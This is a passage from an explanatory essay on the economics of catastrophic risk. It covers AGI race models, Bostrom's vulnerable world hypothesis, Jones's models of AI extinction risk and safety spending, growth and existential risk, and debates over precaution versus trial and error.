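w ≤ X / (c − b)

With a €15 loss, a €1 chip and a €0.05 return, the dividing line is about 15.8 chips. The researchers compared five ranges, each with ten groups of ten students.

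| Range of possible thresholds | Result | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 groups were certain to avoid it, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | No group avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | No group avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One group had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

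The top and bottom rows repeat the 2012 figures, and the middle three give new evidence that closely fits the theory. Cooperation mostly held at a range of 10 chips and collapsed at 20. Better science may therefore bring no benefit for a long time, since narrowing the range from 30 chips to 20 would not have saved any group.

Under the formula, the dividing line moves outwards as the loss grows, which also limits what the experiments can prove about extinction. If the students had stood to lose €150, the line would have been about 158 chips, and they could have sustained full cooperation even with the widest range. A country that expected to lose everything might likewise pay its share despite great uncertainty, but it would have to trust the others to pay theirs. One student can't reach the threshold alone, so everyone buying nothing remains a stable outcome however large the loss.

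According to a review of experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold for catastrophe than when damage increases gradually. But Barrett (2012) found in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* that even when the threshold is known with certainty, treaties typically fail if avoiding the catastrophe is worth only a little more than it costs.

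The students made only one decision that counted and, unlike governments, had no way to punish anyone who broke a pledge. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so a country could lose more by staying out than it gained by letting others protect the ozone layer. Technical standards can also help when each country gains more from adopting them as others do. A treaty used such standards to reduce the oil that tankers released into the sea. Barrett and Dannenberg expect these methods to work better than relying on fear of the catastrophe.

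### Races that add to the danger

The students failed because they contributed too little money to protection. In a race, competitors also gain by making the danger worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an AI developer that risks losing customers to a less cautious rival if it delays a release for more testing.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. A catastrophe would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it.

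In the model, when more firms divide the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction of its own on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative, yet firms race anyway.

Suppose five firms are racing. AGI would bring the winner $100 billion if it went well, but there is a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm $200 billion. The winner can expect

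0.6 × $100 billion − 0.4 × $200 billion = −$20 billion

A firm with no rivals would not build AGI at those odds. But if one of the five firms drops out while the others continue, it still faces the risk of catastrophe and has no chance of the prize. Its expected loss is then $80 billion. If it stays in, it has a one in five chance of winning, and its expected loss falls to $68 billion. All five therefore stay in, although each would be better off if nobody built AGI.

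UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, suggests this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and call for regulation while investing billions in it. If a rule slowed every firm, no firm would have to choose between safety and keeping up with its rivals.

The researchers examined several policies, each of which helps only in some circumstances:

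- Reducing the number of firms weakens the pressure to put speed first.
- Limiting money or computing power slows the arrival of AGI, but its effect on safety depends on the market. Above the critical size it makes a catastrophe less likely. Below it, firms would have spent part of the extra resources on safety, so the limit can backfire.
- A firm that can credibly commit itself to going slowly gives its rivals a reason to slow down too.
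- A cautious public project can offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to take more care.

These results are theoretical and assume that finishing first is enormously valuable. A merger that made the race safer could also raise prices and give one company a great deal of power.

Other models differ on how far competitors can restrain themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop a technology while safety advances at a slower, steady pace. Disaster becomes possible once the technology gets ahead of safety. When the firms are level with each other, both pause if the technology is only slightly ahead of safety, and both race if it is far ahead. A larger lead over safety requires a longer pause. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, it needs four years to close a lead equal to two years of development at top speed. In this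 model, it's easier to stop early than late, and even very fast progress on safety does not rule out a race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives less reason to expect voluntary restraint. It identifies a "suicide region", in which firms develop AGI as fast as possible even though they expect to end up worse off. The prospect of shared ruin does not deter them, whereas the threat of mutual destruction is supposed to deter nuclear powers. Liability could still deter firms. A developer can't know beforehand whether a faulty system would cause a limited disaster or a total one, so the threat of having to pay damages for a limited one gives it a reason to prevent both. This works only if the firm has enough assets to pay those damages.

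Governments face similar pressures. A RAND model of competition between states suggests that their incentives will continue to favour faster development. Whether they could agree to stop depends on what each would do if it were sure the others had stopped. A treaty would need penalties if a state would then try to get ahead, but inspections that could show nobody was cheating might be enough if each state would gladly stop too.

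### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asks what would happen if a future technology were too dangerous for the world's present institutions. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball so far, which he attributes to luck, and they cannot put a ball back because they cannot uninvent a technology.

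Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity might recover from that, so the hypothesis covers more than existential risk.

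| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating | A country can destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons by striking first |
| 2b | Great numbers of people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | Global warming is several times as severe as it really is |
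| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that surprises even those who cooperate | A physics experiment destroys the Earth |

The AGI race resembles a Type 2a problem because the firms know about the risk but have an incentive to go ahead. Countries that leave others to pay for cutting emissions contribute to a Type 2b problem.

Bostrom rejects two general remedies. Halting technology would mean halting almost all invention, and he would count the resulting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives would not achieve enough. If a Type 1 technology appeared, halving the number of people willing to use it for mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because the remaining half could often still cause that destruction. For Type 2b, he thinks a gain of less than 1 percent of income might tempt half the world into a harmful act.

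This leaves *preventive policing*, which would stop almost anyone from preparing mass destruction, and *global governance* strong enough to make states cooperate. To show what the policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would monitor the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 percent of world output.

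Policing would deal mainly with Type 1, and global governance with Types 2a and 2b. A germ that could kill billions after a single release would require both, because one country that refused to police its laboratories would endanger all the others. This is a harder problem than the $10 billion monitoring programme, with which one willing country could protect everyone.

Bostrom also doubts that the world could wait until the danger was clear, because a surveillance system would take years to build, while instructions for a simple weapon could spread in hours or days. Even a clear danger does not guarantee agreement. The nuclear powers have accepted for decades that their weapons could destroy them, and scrapping most of those weapons would have saved money, but they have only partly disarmed.

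He claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He presents it as one reason in favour of these remedies, to weigh against the ways they could go wrong, and does not conclude that the world should adopt them.

### Technologies that disarm each other

The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that the simple urn model leaves out defensive technology. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could make an engineered germ much less dangerous without anyone having to watch every laboratory. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) similarly argues that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire does less damage in a city with fire-resistant materials, a fire service and building codes.

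The essay uses this point to defend rapid progress. Suppose an urn holds one black ball and its antidote. If people draw them one at a time, the black ball has an even chance of coming first. If they draw both at once, the antidote is always available in time. More inventors working on more things would therefore make the world safer, if every dangerous technology has an antidote.

Faster research can also shorten the time between a dangerous technology and its antidote. Suppose the technology is ten years away and the antidote fourteen. If research moved twice as fast, they would arrive after five and seven years, and the gap would shrink from four years to two. But suppose the protection is a monitoring treaty that takes governments ten years to negotiate, however fast research moves. The treaty would be ready just as the danger arrived at the original speed, but five years too late at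 double speed. So acceleration helps most when the protection is a product of research.

Bostrom accepts part of the objection. He says that protective technology can close a vulnerability, and he wants societies to speed up its development and slow down that of dangerous technology. He worries about cases where protection is much harder to invent than the means of destruction. The essay replies that regulators will often slow the wrong things. For example, a ban on using lasers to enrich uranium would stop companies that make fuel for power stations but might not stop North Korea.

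Neither side can show how many dangerous technologies have antidotes. Even if all of them do, somebody has to pay to develop and distribute the antidotes, and Leigh expects markets to neglect this kind of work. Governments could pay for much of it without watching everyone, so it makes sense to try that before anything like Bostrom's surveillance tags.

### Remedies that create dangers of their own

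Bostrom concedes that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions and could make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government guided by a harmful ideology might last indefinitely, because it could forbid people from trying an alternative.

The essay also argues that his remedies would probably increase existential risk. States, rather than lone terrorists, have caused the human-made disasters that came closest to his definition of devastation. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population. A world government would have to stay in power to do its job, which would give it a reason to crush dissent. If 15 percent of humanity resisted and the government killed them, it would have caused the devastation it was meant to prevent. This history shows what states with unchecked power have done, but not how likely a world government would be to do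 the same, or whether that risk would be larger than the one it removed.

Nielsen takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously but is very reluctant to accept Bostrom's answer. He asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with strong guarantees that it would detect preparations for a catastrophe while protecting privacy and other freedoms. He does not yet have a design, but he thinks there is plenty of room to improve on existing surveillance systems because most of them developed with little outside oversight.

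He also suggests changing market incentives. A tax on the harm that AI companies do to outsiders would give them a reason to pay for safety without requiring surveillance of the public. Officials could base part of the tax on past damage, but for a catastrophe they would have to set the rate before there was any damage to measure.

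## Whether richer societies buy safety in time

Countries that neglect a danger today may pay to reduce it once they are richer. Another coat matters much less to someone who owns twenty than to someone who owns one, but the richer person has more to enjoy in life and so more to lose by dying. As people get richer, they should therefore be willing to give up a growing share of their income for safety. However, the research that makes them richer can also create new dangers, so their caution may come too late.

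### What a year of life is worth

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares the value of a year of life with what a person consumes in that year:

v = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here c is yearly consumption, u(c) is the benefit, or utility, a person gets from it, and u′(c) is the extra utility from one more dollar. For Americans, v is about 6, since typical estimates of the value of a year of life are around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000 a year.

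How fast v rises with consumption depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to people. With *logarithmic utility*, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With *bounded utility*, utility rises toward a ceiling as consumption grows but never reaches it. If Americans' consumption doubled, v would rise from 6 to about 6.7 with logarithmic utility, but to 13 with a common version of bounded utility.

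Rich countries seem to put more effort into health and safety than they used to. Clancy updates evidence that Jones gathered for a 2016 paper and finds that drugs and medical devices, long about 2 percent of American patents, now make up more than 10 percent. Since 1981, governments have also tended to spend a growing share of their civilian research money on health and the environment. In a 2023 study, Singla used software to read the cost estimates that American law requires for major regulations, and found that the total cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules rose from almost nothing in 1970 to $1 trillion in 2018.

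This evidence is weaker for catastrophic risks than for ordinary ones. Medicines are a form of safety that markets supply, and medical patents might have multiplied simply because biology advanced. Regulatory costs are more relevant, because many rules protect people who are not customers. But high costs can also mean that the rules are wasteful.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones imagines an AI that raises economic growth from its usual 2 percent a year to 10 percent, but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone each year it is used. In his simplest model, society can switch the AI off at any point and keep the living standard it has reached.

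Another year of use raises consumption by 10 percent in every later year. It also brings a 1 percent chance of losing all those years, each of which is worth v times a year's consumption. Society should therefore keep going as long as

1% × v < 10%

At today's v of 6, the risk is equivalent to a 6 percent loss, and the AI is worth using. As people get richer, v rises, and they should stop using the AI when v reaches 10.

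With logarithmic utility, v = 6 + ln(c), where c is now a multiple of today's consumption. For v to reach 10, ln(c) must reach 4, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. Continuous growth of 10 percent a year takes 40 years to do this. The chance of extinction along the way is

1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) = 33%

With the bounded utility in the earlier example, v = 7c − 1. This reaches 10 when c is 11/7, so society stops once consumption has risen by 57 percent. That takes about four and a half years, and the chance of extinction is about 4 percent.

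Jones made up the risk figures for illustration, and the result is very sensitive to them. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the loss from it would be 12 percent from the start, and society should not use the AI at all under either kind of utility. Nobody can yet measure the real risk precisely enough to distinguish 1 percent from 2 percent.

Bounded utility seems the better guide to how much risk society should accept. In a second model, Jones considers an AI that immediately provides unlimited consumption but carries a one-time risk of extinction. Logarithmic utility implies that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing, whereas bounded utility implies that it should refuse a risk above about 7 percent.

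The prospect of longer lives can justify taking a larger risk with AI. Suppose the AI produces 10 percent growth and halves the ordinary death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The highest acceptable risk then rises from about 5 percent to 29 percent, even with bounded utility, because extra years of life do not lose their value as extra consumption does. As people get richer, they therefore become less willing to risk their lives for more wealth, but they might still take a large risk in the hope of curing cancer.

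People in poor countries also have more to gain from growth, so they may accept risks that richer people would refuse. If a technology endangers everyone, the caution of rich countries will not protect them from a poorer country that goes ahead with it.

Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person faces the same risk. People who think extinction is worse would accept less risk.

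### How much to spend on AI safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that advanced AI is coming and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. By that standard, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

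His main example assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Counting only people alive today, he calculates that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. He then ran the model ten million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

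Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, reports that one percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told him that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The percentages look too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 a person if a life is valued at $10 million. In the March 2025 draft, Jones appears to have measured the cost of a decade's spending as if it were one year's.

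A simpler calculation avoids this problem. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 a person, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. Under the assumptions of Jones's main example, the spending would cut the risk by only about 0.03 points. But he also cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. If the risk were 5 percent, the same spending would cut it by about 0.17 points and be worth twice its cost.

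The case for spending 1 percent of GDP on safety is therefore strong if the risk is several percent. If the risk is only 1 percent, the case depends on finding cheaper safety measures than Jones assumed, or on giving weight to future generations.

### Why faster growth might lower the total risk

In the AI example, society is perfectly safe once it switches the AI off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that stagnation is dangerous if risky technologies already exist. Growth can then reduce risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people willing to pay for safety sooner. They conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

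Their argument uses the *hazard rate*, the probability of catastrophe in a given period, provided none has happened before. The chance of surviving indefinitely is

S = e^(−H)

where H is the sum of the hazard rates in all future years. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, H grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain sooner or later.

Suppose the world has to pass through three stages of technology before it becomes safe, with yearly risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 percent. If each stage lasts 50 years, the yearly risks add up to H = 0.25, and the chance of survival is 78 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years, H falls to 0.125 and the chance of survival rises to 88 percent. People would reach the most dangerous stage sooner but get through it in half the time.

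A world that stopped at the first stage would take 250 years to accumulate as much risk as the slower of these two paths. A contributor to the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* argues that standing still might be better if the risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high. In the example, stopping is worse in the end only because a safe stage lies ahead, so someone who doubts that this stage exists has good reason to prefer stopping.

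Trammell and Aschenbrenner's December 2024 draft explains why a safe stage might come. A planner decides what fraction, x, of the consumption that technology makes possible people may enjoy, and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is

δ = k × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, k is a constant, and α and β determine how strongly technology and consumption choices affect the risk. In the draft's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard rate doubles. If technology doubles and the planner halves x, people consume as much as before and the hazard rate falls by half, because 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2.

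While people are poor, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once they are rich enough, the planner starts giving up consumption for safety, and the hazard rate falls. Economists call this rise and fall a *Kuznets curve*, and some expect pollution to follow the same pattern as countries develop. How fast the hazard rate falls again depends on the utility function. If utility is bounded, the rate falls fast enough to give the world a chance of surviving indefinitely, but if utility is logarithmic, the rate falls too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

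The simulation starts in 1949 and assumes a risk of about 0.1 percent a year today. The risk peaks around 2050, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent. Suddenly gaining ten years' progress would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, so faster growth may not help much even when it does help.

Growth looks less safe if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes the December 2025 text on this point. If faster growth only brings the same risky experiments forward, the total risk does not change, but if faster experimentation raises the hazard rate more than proportionally, faster growth adds to the risk. In that case there may be a safest speed, which is above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

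2PM concludes that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." This goes further than Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, in which growth lowers risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. In their 2024 draft, they say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies.

### Whether anyone acts like the planner

The planner acts for the whole world, but a real government gets only part of the benefit when its country gives up consumption for safety, as with the disease-monitoring programme. Suppose the world consists of 25 equal countries, each setting its own policy and counting only its own citizens' lives. With the simulation's other figures unchanged, they would start giving up consumption for safety more than a century later than the planner. By then the risk would be about 2 percent a year, compared with a peak below 0.2 percent under the planner.

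Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could overturn their result. In one example, safety improves at a fixed pace regardless of growth, and fast enough technological progress makes a catastrophe certain. They also cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think this figure greatly understates the total effort, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and many measures that also prevent smaller disasters.

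The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that wealth has much to do with the worst risks. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model assumed that consumption drives existential risk, when technology is the more plausible cause. The 2024 draft makes the risk depend on technology too, and presents this as an answer to his objection.

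It answers only part of the objection, because the planner still buys safety by giving up consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so a society that holds its consumption steady and spends all its extra wealth on safety can always reduce the risk. That is plausible for pollution, since a richer country can afford cleaner factories, but less so for a weapon anyone can make from published instructions. Aschenbrenner warned in 2020 that a catastrophe might be impossible to avert if economic growth adds a lot of danger and safety research soon runs into diminishing returns.

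Rivalry can also cancel the effect of wealth on safety. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that countries may pay for war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however much their people consume. Jones told Gilson that AI companies keep racing partly because each may consider itself safer than the others. Greater wealth would not by itself end such a race and would give the competitors more money to spend on it.

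### Steering research towards safety

The models so far compare faster and slower growth in technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines and discouraging tools for engineering germs may work better than changing the overall pace.

A 2012 model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, which Clancy summarises, shows how governments might redirect research. In the model, energy can be dirty or clean. Dirty energy is more efficient at first, so everyone buys it. Inventors earn more by improving what people already buy, so clean energy falls further behind. Without government action, this continues until the climate collapses.

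A tax on dirty energy and subsidies for clean research can reverse the process. Once clean energy is more efficient, people buy it without encouragement, inventors work on it because it sells, and the government may be able to end its support.

Waiting makes the switch to clean energy take longer. Suppose dirty energy is twice as efficient as clean energy and research improves it by 2 percent a year. If the government shifts all research to clean energy today, and clean energy then improves by 5 percent a year, it catches up in about 14 years. If the government waits ten years, dirty energy will be 2.4 times as efficient, and catching up will take about 18 years from then.

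The method relies on a clean product that can replace the dirty one, as new gases replaced CFCs in refrigerators. If nothing can replace fossil fuels, avoiding catastrophe in the model requires permanently slower growth or no growth at all.

Clancy suggests applying the same approach to AI. Governments would shrink the market for systems that do not reliably act in people's interests and subsidise research on systems that do. Jones similarly suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that run AI, to pay for safety research. This tax would cost careful developers as much as careless ones, so it would not by itself favour safer systems.

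If developers found a way to make AI safe without making it less useful, customers might choose it without further subsidies. Other safety measures, such as disease monitoring, would need public money for as long as the danger lasted.

### Telling safe research from dangerous research

In 2002, Bostrom proposed speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, which he called *differential technological development*. He thought governments probably could not stop a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order.

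Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. Like a lock that won't stop a determined burglar, an imperfect ban can still be worth having. Public opposition seems to have stopped or delayed some nuclear technologies by making them more expensive to develop. ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and since 2018 the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to match ASML's machines.

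A temporary delay can be worthwhile if researchers use it to make later stages safer. In the three-stage example, a ten-year pause during the first stage adds 0.01 to H. If researchers used those years to find protections that cut the second stage's risk by a tenth, they would subtract 0.015 from H, more than the pause added. If they found nothing, the pause would increase the overall risk.

It is often hard to judge which technologies will help defenders more than attackers. Nielsen gives five examples on which well-informed people could disagree.

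| Technology | Why it might reduce risk | Why it might add to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back | They discourage anyone from attacking first | They allow one country to devastate another |
| A shield against missiles | It protects a country from attack | Its owner may become more willing to strike first |
| Brain-computer interfaces | They might help people keep up with advanced AI | Companies or governments might use them to control people |
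| Vaccines | They protect people from disease | An attacker could vaccinate its own side before spreading a germ |
| Geoengineering, or deliberate changes to the climate | It might limit global warming | It might disrupt the Indian monsoon and threaten food supplies |

Nielsen thinks vaccines clearly reduce risk overall, but he finds some other cases much harder to judge. The effect often depends on who has the technology and how they intend to use it, which funders cannot know when the research begins.

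Opinions about which technologies are protective also change as people worry about different dangers. In 2002 Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early, partly because it could speed up the development of defences against dangerous nanotechnology, such as tiny machines that copy themselves. Nielsen points out that it could speed up the development of nanotechnology weapons even more. He suspects that few people would now consider work on superintelligence protective, though he thinks it increasingly plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop other defences.

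Existing technologies are easier to classify. Fire-resistant building materials and better aircraft safety engineering clearly reduce risk, and people can check the results. For newer technologies, Nielsen recommends that independent evaluators with different backgrounds regularly reassess whether the research still makes the world safer. He also wants historians to study which past inventions were unexpectedly helpful or harmful.

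## The case for and against acting before the first disaster

Funders have little evidence for judging whether new research will make the world safer, and governments have just as little for deciding whether to stop a technology that has not yet hurt anyone. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought governments should seldom stop such a technology. He argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that trial and error makes people safer as well as richer, and Thierer drew on the book for his defence of permissionless innovation.

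### Why Wildavsky defended trial and error

Soon after the Three Mile Island accident, Wildavsky (1979) wrote *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*. He thought opponents of nuclear power were demanding a guarantee against mistakes before anyone tried a technology. He objected that people who must know how an action will turn out before they take it can never do anything new, and wrote that the steam engine would not have passed such a test.

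He thought the standard would keep people ignorant of dangers as well as benefits. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and their makers and users bear the consequences of the faults. Later users get a better machine because someone found those faults. With fewer trials, more faults stay hidden.

Precautions also use up money that might have made people safer in other ways. In an encyclopaedia article for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky cite the lawyer Peter Huber's estimate that a 15 percent rise in income would reduce a 45-year-old manufacturing worker's risk of death about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. If every $10 million taken from people's incomes leads to one extra death, a rule that costs $50 million for each life it saves would cause five deaths for each one it prevents.

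The economist Martin Katzman, reviewing *Searching for Safety*, accepted the broad historical link between wealth and health but doubted that each extra dollar improves health in a rich country. He pointed out that people in Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada. If an extra dollar buys little health, an expensive safety rule does less hidden damage to health than Huber's figure implies.

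Wildavsky's third concern was the ability to recover from surprises, which he called *resilience*. He contrasted it with *anticipation*, the attempt to predict and prevent harm. Banning a drug is anticipation, while a drug industry that can invent treatments for new diseases is a source of resilience. In the book's chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, he argued that anticipation works better only when people know what will happen, when, how to prevent it and how much to do, and then act on that knowledge. Resilience requires much less foresight, because wealth, skill and good communications help in many different emergencies.

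The sociologist James Short agreed with Wildavsky that people need to take some risks to become safer, but thought he gave trial and error too much credit. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Short argued that scientists discovered many hazards through research and careful monitoring, and that governments had to organise much of that monitoring. He also objected that Wildavsky added up society's gains and losses without asking who gained and who lost. People hurt by someone else's experiment may get little comfort from what others learn.

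### What Wildavsky allowed for irreversible harm

Wildavsky accepted some anticipation. In the 1979 letter he wanted a balance in which people guard in advance against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils and deal with the rest as they come. According to its publisher's summary, *Searching for Safety* accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that more foresight would be needed if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe. People would then "need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". They presented this situation as hypothetical and did not say how a government could recognize it.

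His own theory also gives a reason for the exception. His "rule of sacrifice" holds that a system stays stable because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. When a company goes bankrupt, for example, its rivals learn from its mistakes. The rule gives no reason to risk the whole system, because no part would survive to learn from the failure. Short adds that backups help only if they do not fail for the same reason as the part they replace.

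Wildavsky would probably have resisted a broad reading of this exception. He warned that people can imagine endless disasters and that proving none of them will happen is extremely expensive. Small firms could not afford the proof, so a few large organisations would dominate. These would tend to respond to danger in the same way, and so make the same mistakes. He also thought that a proper assessment already gives more weight to worse outcomes, so adding a further safety margin counts their severity twice.

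### Sunstein's narrower principles

The *precautionary principle* holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off protection against a serious threat. Its strongest form requires regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the law professor Cass Sunstein rejected this version as "literally paralyzing", because regulating and not regulating both carry risks and the principle forbids both.

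Three years later, Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposed two narrower principles. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When a catastrophe is possible, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case.

An option can be worth buying. Suppose, for example, that a project would bring $10 billion in benefits but has a 10 percent chance of also doing $50 billion of permanent damage, and that a five-year delay would cost $1 billion.

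| Decision | Calculation | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | $10 billion − 10% × $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Wait, find out whether the damage would happen, and go ahead only if it would not | 90% × $10 billion − $1 billion | $8 billion |
| Wait, learn nothing, and go ahead anyway | $10 billion − $5 billion − $1 billion | $4 billion |

The delay is worthwhile if people learn enough during it to change their decision. Wildavsky expected them to learn mostly by using a technology, in which case a delay only postpones that learning. Sunstein's approach is more attractive when scientists can study the danger without exposing everyone to it.

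### Why a good bet should not stake everything

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander shares much of Wildavsky's enthusiasm for technology but draws a line at risks to the whole world. In Astral Codex Ten's *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, he imagines a gambler with $1,000 who can bet on a coin once a day at double or nothing and guesses right 75 percent of the time. Every dollar staked returns $1.50 on average, so the bet is excellent. The question is how much to stake. After five days, the results are:

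| Stake each day | Average result | Middle result | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the money | $7,594 | $0 | 76% |
| Half the money | $3,052 | $2,531 | None |
| $1 | $1,002.50 | $1,003 | None |

Staking everything gives the best average only because of a small chance of an enormous win. Under the *Kelly criterion*, a rule for making money grow as fast as possible in the long run, you would stake half at these odds. Alexander compares most technologies to such partial bets. Leaded petrol and thalidomide were bad losses, but society could carry on and try something else. Developing a technology that could destroy the world is like staking everything, because society could not recover from a loss.

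The same arithmetic applies at much better odds. If a civilization takes a 1 percent risk of destroying itself 100 times, and the risks are independent, its chance of surviving them all is

0.99^100 = 0.37

If each project carries a 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving 100 projects is only about 37 percent. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 the chance is about 90 percent, and with 1 in 10,000 it is about 99 percent. Someone who approves each project separately because a 99 percent chance of survival seems high enough will miss the combined risk.

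The gambling example is an imperfect guide to policy because a gambler can choose any stake, while a society may have to accept or refuse a technology as a whole. Alexander concedes that every invention, including the first vaccine, carries some tiny chance of disaster, and he does not want people to give up AI forever. His argument supports looking for ways to put less at risk, such as a trial in a sealed laboratory, before deciding whether to go further.

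### Precautions carry risks too

Refusing a technology can also lead to deaths. Sunstein (2005) argues in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change* that people can follow a general rule of precaution only by ignoring some of the dangers. They notice the ones that come easily to mind and overlook those that the precaution creates. Walter Olson gives examples in *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, his review of Wildavsky's book in Reason. If safety measures raise the price of air tickets, more people travel by car, which is more dangerous. If protesters block nuclear plants, power companies burn more coal.

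This reply changes the arithmetic of the repeated bet. Suppose refusing each of the 100 technologies carried a 0.5 percent risk of destruction, because some of them would have protected the civilization against a plague or an asteroid. Its chance of surviving all 100 refusals would be 61 percent, which is better than the 37 percent from accepting every technology but still far from safe. If each refusal carried a 2 percent risk, the chance would fall to 13 percent, and refusing would be more dangerous than accepting.

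However, the risks on the two sides often differ in kind. Extra road deaths and coal smoke are terrible, but a country can notice them and reverse the policy. The case for precaution is therefore strongest when the technology threatens everyone and precaution risks only losses people can repair, and weakest when delay itself leaves everyone exposed. Five cases show how scientists and governments have acted on such warnings.

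### Recombinant DNA

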